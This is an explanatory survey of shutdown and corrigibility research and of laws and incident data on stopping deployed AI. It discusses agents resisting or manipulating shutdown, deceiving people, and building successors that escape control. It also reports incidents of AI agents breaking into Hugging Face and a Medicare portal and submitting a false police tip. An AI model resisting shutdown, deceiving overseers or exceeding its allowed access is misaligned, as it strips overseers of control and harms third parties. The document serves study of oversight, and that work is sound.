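The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved theorems that explain why it is hard to make an agent neutral about shutdown. They cover agents with complete preferences, meaning that, between any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Under further conditions that seem mild, such agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

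More patient agents will give up more reward to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 each day and values each day's reward at 90 percent of the previous day's. Its future rewards are worth 10 in total, so it would give up as much as 1 to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate shutdown. If it values each day's reward at 99 percent of the previous day's, its future rewards are worth 100, and it would give up as much as 10.

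Thornley proposes agents with *incomplete preferences*, which have no preference between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. This differs from indifference. Suppose an agent can either stop today with a result of 5 or run until tomorrow with a result of 10. If it were indifferent between the two, raising the first result to 5.5 would make it choose to stop today. An agent with incomplete preferences would still prefer neither, so small rewards can't make it prefer a longer or shorter run.

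Such an agent compares plans separately for each length of time it might run. Suppose disabling the button lowers the result from 5 to 4 if the agent stops today, and from 10 to 9 if it runs until tomorrow. Disabling the button is worse in both cases, so the agent doesn't do it. Clark acknowledges that the veto argument doesn't apply to these agents, because the argument assumes complete preferences.

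One objection is that the agent may still manipulate the people who control the shutdown button if doing so takes no time or resources, because it has no preference against it. Thornley answers that resisting shutdown will almost always use up at least some of either. The agent may also manipulate people because it does better that way however long it runs, as when hiding A's late deliveries gets an order approved. Incomplete preferences keep the agent stoppable without making it honest, so a designer needs a separate safeguard against deception.

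Hudson raises a different problem, which is that the agent can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run after the command. A plan that loses 1 if the agent stops and gains 100 if it continues will almost certainly lose, but an agent that gives both possibilities equal weight would choose it. Hudson adds that the approach can reduce performance.

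The agent takes an early stop seriously even when one is unlikely, which could also help protect alternatives. If its goal includes having B available when it stops, it has a reason to pay for B's extension that an agent with utility indifference doesn't have. The designer would have to put B into the goal, because incomplete preferences about running time don't by themselves give the agent a reason to keep B available.

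#### Safety before the task

Aran Nayebi's 2025 design gives an agent five separate objectives, in this order:

1. Defer to the human.
2. Preserve the human's access to the off switch.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Have little impact on the world beyond the task.
5. Do the task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at a lower level can't make up for a violation at a higher one. Suppose the weights are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and each objective scores between 0 and 1. An agent that completely fails to defer loses 16, and the other objectives together add at most 15. But if it loses only 0.05 of the deference score, the penalty is 0.8, which a perfect task score can outweigh. The gaps between the weights therefore have to be large enough that the penalty for even the smallest violation that matters exceeds anything the lower objectives can add.

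Nayebi proves that the design gives exact corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. Nayebi also proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation for agents that act over many steps and create other agents. This limit accounts for errors in what the agent has learned and in how it plans, but it is useful only if those errors are small.

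The guarantees don't cover an agent that an attacker has altered. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate the safety conditions. It is possible, however, to check efficiently whether the agent will violate them within a fixed number of steps.

This design comes closer than most to protecting alternatives, because it makes low impact a separate objective and ranks it above the task. Suppose an early notice to the losing bidders would reduce the low-impact score from 1 to 0. The agent would lose 2 by sending it and could gain at most 1 from the task, so it would wait. But the low-impact objective builds on attainable utility preservation, so it doesn't penalise the agent for letting B's offer expire. The agent would also give up B if keeping the offer open conflicted with deference, access to the switch or honesty.

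### Handing over in unfamiliar situations

All of these designs except the low-impact objective rely on a person to notice that something is wrong or on the designer to specify what should remain available. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that hands control to a *mentor* when it no longer expects things to go well. The mentor may be a trusted person or another AI system.

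The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is also possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and a great deal to lose. If it estimates a probability p that its rewards are about to drop to −L permanently, the value it expects is at most

> 1 − (L + 1) × p

The agent hands over control when this value is −1 or less, which must happen once p reaches 2/(L + 1). A 2 percent chance of disaster is therefore enough when L is 99, and a 0.2 percent chance is enough when L is 999. The agent also hands over control at random to learn from its mentors. The chance of starting one of these sessions falls from 10 percent at step 1,000 to 1 percent at step one million.

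Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own planning never causes a given kind of event before a mentor has caused it. The event has to be simple enough for a short program to recognise, and each extra bit of program length doubles the L required.

This could protect B without a rule about bidders. If no mentor has ever notified losing bidders before the final choice of supplier, and L is large enough, the agent will leave the first such notice to a mentor. But once mentors have sent enough of these notices, the agent may send them too. Offers also expire every day in an ordinary purchasing department, so the agent may learn that this is normal and let B's offer lapse without handing over to a mentor, and a mentor who takes over at 17:30 cannot bring it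 back.

The method can't distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty, so it may prevent the agent from doing anything much better than its mentors could. Ebtekar and Cohen reply that more capable or adventurous mentors could widen what the agent does, if someone can establish that those mentors are safe. A greater practical obstacle is that no computer can run the agent exactly as defined, and they haven't tested an approximation. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who stopped the original could be unable to stop the successor.

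### What each proposal protects

| Proposal | What it secures | What it leaves open about alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | In the long run, interruptions don't teach the agent to avoid or seek them | The state of the world when someone interrupts the agent |
| Utility indifference | No gain from causing or preventing a press of the button | The agent has no reason to maintain anything useful only after a press, including the shutdown mechanism |
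| Causal indifference | The agent also prepares to obey a shutdown request | Alternatives count only if the shutdown goal values them |
| Corrigibility transformation | The agent accepts changes to its goal without performing worse beforehand | Damage before the request, and options useful only after it |
| Shutdown instructability | Obedience, a vigilant human, and a shutdown that is harmless on average | Which acceptable outcome remains, and individual cases where stopping does harm |
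| Non-obstruction | The human does at least as well as she would by shutting the agent down | The agent may have made shutdown costly |
| Incomplete preferences | The agent won't pay to change how long it runs | Alternatives count only if the goal values them when the agent stops |
| Nayebi's ordered objectives | Deference, access to the switch, honesty and low impact come before the task | Options that expire while the agent does nothing |
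| Golden Handcuffs | The agent leaves simple, unprecedented events to a mentor | Options lost through familiar events, or before the mentor takes over |

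## How often deployed systems are stopped, and what the law requires

Researchers have tested most of these agent designs only in theory or in small experiments. Systems already in use depend on people and institutions to stop them, and the best available record suggests that this rarely happens. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) screened about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. In roughly 80 percent of those, nothing stopped the system.

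### What stopped harmful systems

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which held 1,480 entries in May 2026. Perez, a law professor, used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then applied the rules to the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. The analysis excludes 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

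Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining incidents. Something did in the other 241:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the developer or another private body | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The stops people usually mean by "kill switch" are in the last row and make up 13 percent of the total.

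In this study, a system can count as stopped even if nobody prevented the harm. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX counts, although it came after two fatal crashes, and so does Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The rules exclude withdrawals that follow a completed harm, so a shopping centre that put away its security robots within days of one hitting a child counts as having no stop. It is hard to see why the same rule doesn't exclude Uber's case. The study measures how often the activity ended, but it doesn't record whether people could undo what a system had done or recover what they had lost.

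### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system wasn't stopped, someone had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, no stop was available, either because nobody had the legal authority to carry one out or require it (506 incidents) or because nobody had built the necessary technology (126).

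COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. American courts could have stopped using it at any time, but no institution had the job of reviewing it and suspending it if necessary. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is an example of missing technology, because the car's cameras didn't distinguish a white lorry from the bright sky behind it.

The table sorts the same 632 incidents first by type of harm and then by type of system. An agentic system here is one that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision.

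| Group | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

A new legal power to halt AI systems could therefore help with a biased scoring program, but it would do little about a delivery robot that can't reliably detect a child. Physical harm doesn't always involve a moving machine. Of the 51 cases of physical harm with missing technology, 18 concerned chatbots, mostly in connection with self-harm or bad medical advice.

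The share of systems that were stopped rose with autonomy, from 18 percent of non-agentic systems to 23 percent of those that assist a human decision and 32 percent of agentic ones. Institutions may be more wary of autonomous systems, or those systems may be more dangerous, and the data can't separate these explanations. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, which is the main worry in shutdown theory. But agentic systems made up only about a tenth of the incidents, and the data end in May 2026, before several serious incidents with AI agents that summer.

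### How far to trust the figures

The 80 percent figure doesn't measure the chance that a harmful system will keep running, because the database contains only reported events. A system that an engineer switches off before it hurts anyone is unlikely to appear. Public harms such as deepfakes are also easier to report than wrong decisions inside a company.

Machine coding adds another source of error. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models gave the same answer in 91 percent of incidents on whether AI was central, 80 percent on what stopped the system, and 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Because some agreement would occur by chance, it was also scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 difficult or important incidents on which they had agreed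 and changed the coding of five.

The finding that most systems weren't stopped holds up well despite these problems. Perez decided in advance how to settle disagreements and resolved the remaining doubtful cases against the article's argument. Resolving them the other way raises the share without a stop to about 86 percent. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share is 82.6 percent.

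The finding that authority was usually missing is much less certain. Under one rule, the models treated harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 incidents with missing authority. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the share with missing authority would fall from 80 to 41 percent. Perez argues that these cases mainly lack a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders, but accepts that reliable screening in advance isn't technically feasible either. The result for physical harm doesn't depend on this choice, because the rule could only increase the number of legal gaps.

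### When stopping one part isn't enough

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop:

- **Simple:** anyone who sees the danger can press a button, as on an escalator.
- **Sequenced:** trained people have to shut the system down in a set order.
- **Networked:** halting one part affects the others, as on a railway, so people have to coordinate.
- **Distributed:** several organisations each control part of the system and none can halt all of it. This is the case for AI agents, which may also act to avoid being stopped.

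A chemical plant must be shut down in sequence. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials in balance, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or toxic release that the operators wanted to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the sequence in advance, and automatic equipment brings the plant to a defined safe state if a measurement crosses a limit. US rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. After a refinery fire in 2012, California also gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, since the person who notices a leak often doesn't run the unit.

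These arrangements still work only if someone understands the signal. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, alarms went off for high pressure, but the operators blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, and four workers died.

AI agents present similar difficulties, and the fact that their parts belong to different companies adds another. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Stopping the model prevents new output, but other programs may still carry out instructions it has already sent. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that people need to find out what happened.

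Suppose the purchasing agent orders from A at 16:00 and schedules notices to the losing bidders for 16:30. The reviewer has the model shut off at 16:10, but the company's mail server sends the notices anyway, and B sells its stock. A full shutdown could do just as much damage if B has agreed to hold its parts only as long as the agent renews the reservation every half hour, because the reservation would lapse. It would be safer to hold outgoing messages, hand the reservation to a person, and list the open offers and their deadlines before stopping the model.

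In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but couldn't shut down agents it hadn't identified.

A stop can also affect more users than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including American users, whom the order didn't cover. It restored access in stages and finished on 1 July.

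### Two actions that came to light months later

Stopping a system does not help when the action ended before anyone noticed it. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), detecting and reporting this took about two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described the impact of this and similar actions as minimal. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

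By the time the tip came to light, no action was still in progress to stop. The police could still discard the tip, and because it had been marked as spam, there was probably little else to undo. If detectives had believed it, Anthropic could have told them it was false, but it couldn't have given back the time they had spent on it or undone the questioning of an innocent person. The outcome depended on how the police handled the tip, because Anthropic's correction came too late to make much difference.

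The second case involved personal data. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

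After a breach, a company can delete any copies it holds and the portal's owner can close the security gap, but neither can undo a disclosure once someone has seen the data. The owner can also check its logs, change passwords and warn the people affected. These steps protect people best in the first hours or days, so the three-month delay made them much less useful, even if few of them turned out to be necessary in this case.

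Some laws now set much shorter deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. Perez lists deadlines of fifteen days in California, 72 hours in New York from January 2027, and two to fifteen days under the EU's AI Act, depending on the type of incident. The two cases may not meet these laws' definitions. The deadlines also don't help while the company doesn't know what its agent has done.

### European rules on human intervention

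Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse the output" and can use a stop button or a similar procedure to halt the system "in a safe state".

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and a year later to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company can find the date that applies to its system in the version of the Act now in force.

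The power to reverse an output comes closer to protecting alternatives than a stop button does, but like the purchasing reviewer's cancel button, it can be used too late. Suppose a hiring system rejects an applicant on Monday and a recruiter overrides the rejection on Friday. By then, the applicant may have accepted another job. Article 14 doesn't require the company to delay rejection letters until someone has reviewed the decisions.

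Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or say who may order a halt and on what evidence. The company using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but the company may lack the information to judge. No public authority can press the stop button directly.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

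How much a human has to do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated is a matter of interpretation. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, separate three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner:

| Arrangement | What the driver can do |
|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Accept or reject a single route |
| Endpoint action | Choose from several routes at the end |
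| Involved interaction | Influence the plan throughout, from the departure time to the number of stops |

Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring provides neither the "meaningful" oversight expected under the GDPR nor the "effective" oversight required by the AI Act, because the human can halt the process but can't change its result. On this reading, a reviewer who can only cancel the order with A isn't meaningfully overseeing the choice of supplier. Chiodo and colleagues would like the law to encourage involved interaction, though after many exchanges between person and machine, it becomes harder to establish which of them caused a bad outcome.

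People can also have less control over a decision in practice than they do formally. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, lenders formally made the final decision, but the court treated the agency's automated score as a decision in its own right because lenders relied on it so heavily.

#### The data protection supervisor's guidance

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) offers practical guidance and expressly avoids legal interpretation. It puts most weight on oversight while a system is running, because a person can then still step in before an output takes effect. Checking a sample of decisions afterwards takes fewer resources, but harm may already have happened, and people whose cases aren't in the sample may never get a correction.

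The guidance adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs a way to intervene, enough information, the freedom to disagree with the system, and intentions that fit the role. These resemble the conditions for recovering supplier B, except that none of them requires the other options to still be available. The EDPS does say elsewhere that organisations should give reviewers enough time.

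Poland's employment services show how a formal power to override automated decisions can fail. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The employment service still offered the other kinds of support, but a job seeker whose adviser wasn't free to change the result had little chance of getting them. Green's review of oversight policies raised similar doubts about what reviewers can do in practice.

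### Forty instruments and what they leave behind

Perez also surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible.

| Instrument | What someone can or must stop | What has to remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system, its use or its sale | An undefined "safe state" |
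| Korea, informatization act | A running system, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | Not specified |
| Korea, AI act | Conduct that breaches the act's safety duties | Not specified |
| Vietnam, AI law | A system involved in a serious incident | Not specified |
| China, 2023 generative AI rules | Illegal content, or a service that doesn't correct violations | Not specified |
| China, 2026 rules on human-like AI | A service with a major security threat | Records of the event |
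| California, AI Transparency Act | A licensee's use of a system that can no longer label its content | Not specified |

Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and the first of the Korean laws deal with stopping a system in operation. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include commitments to delay development or withhold a release, but don't provide for stopping a model that is already running.

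None of the seven stopping provisions requires that the overseer still have an acceptable alternative after the halt. The 2026 Chinese rules come slightly closer in a separate article, which requires providers to notify users before a service ends, giving them some time to find another. Under the AI Act, providers may use backup plans to make systems robust, but they don't have to. The survey isn't exhaustive, and it leaves out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, so other legislation may protect some alternatives without mentioning AI.

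Two American proposals address the consequences of stopping an AI system. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require a company to preserve the model and its operating data when the government orders a stop. Preserving them would help investigators and perhaps make it easier to restart the system, but it wouldn't keep a hospital that relies on the system running in the meantime.

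Perez would go further and limit the irreversible changes an agent can make before a stop takes effect. The law would require a delay before certain actions, such as bank transfers and file deletions, become final. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service without AI, enough to assess patients or authorise payments. Institutions would also keep copies of essential records where the agent can't reach them.

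These measures protect alternatives directly, and they work even if nobody notices a problem until after the agent has acted. But a compulsory delay would also hold up legitimate payments. Perez would limit it to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, and would make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

### Reversal as part of interruptibility

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, produced with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for more than most of these laws require. Its companion report on AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the controls. This is much broader than safe interruptibility, which concerns only what an agent learns from interruptions.

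The report also says that whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects when necessary, as well as for halting it. That may be the company using the agent, the platform it runs on, or both. One technique the report describes is Google Cloud's "undo stack", which groups an agent's actions so that people can reverse each group as a unit.

The consensus is a scientific document with no legal force, and no one can fully guarantee what it describes as possible "at any point". Bengio and colleagues note that some actions may be irreversible. They partly address this in a separate principle on human oversight, which calls for human decisions at points that depend on an action's risk and reversibility. They cite Singapore government guidance that calls for human approval before irreversible actions.

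Even this combination could miss the loss of B. The system might place the order with A without approval because the order is reversible, but reversing it later wouldn't renew B's offer.
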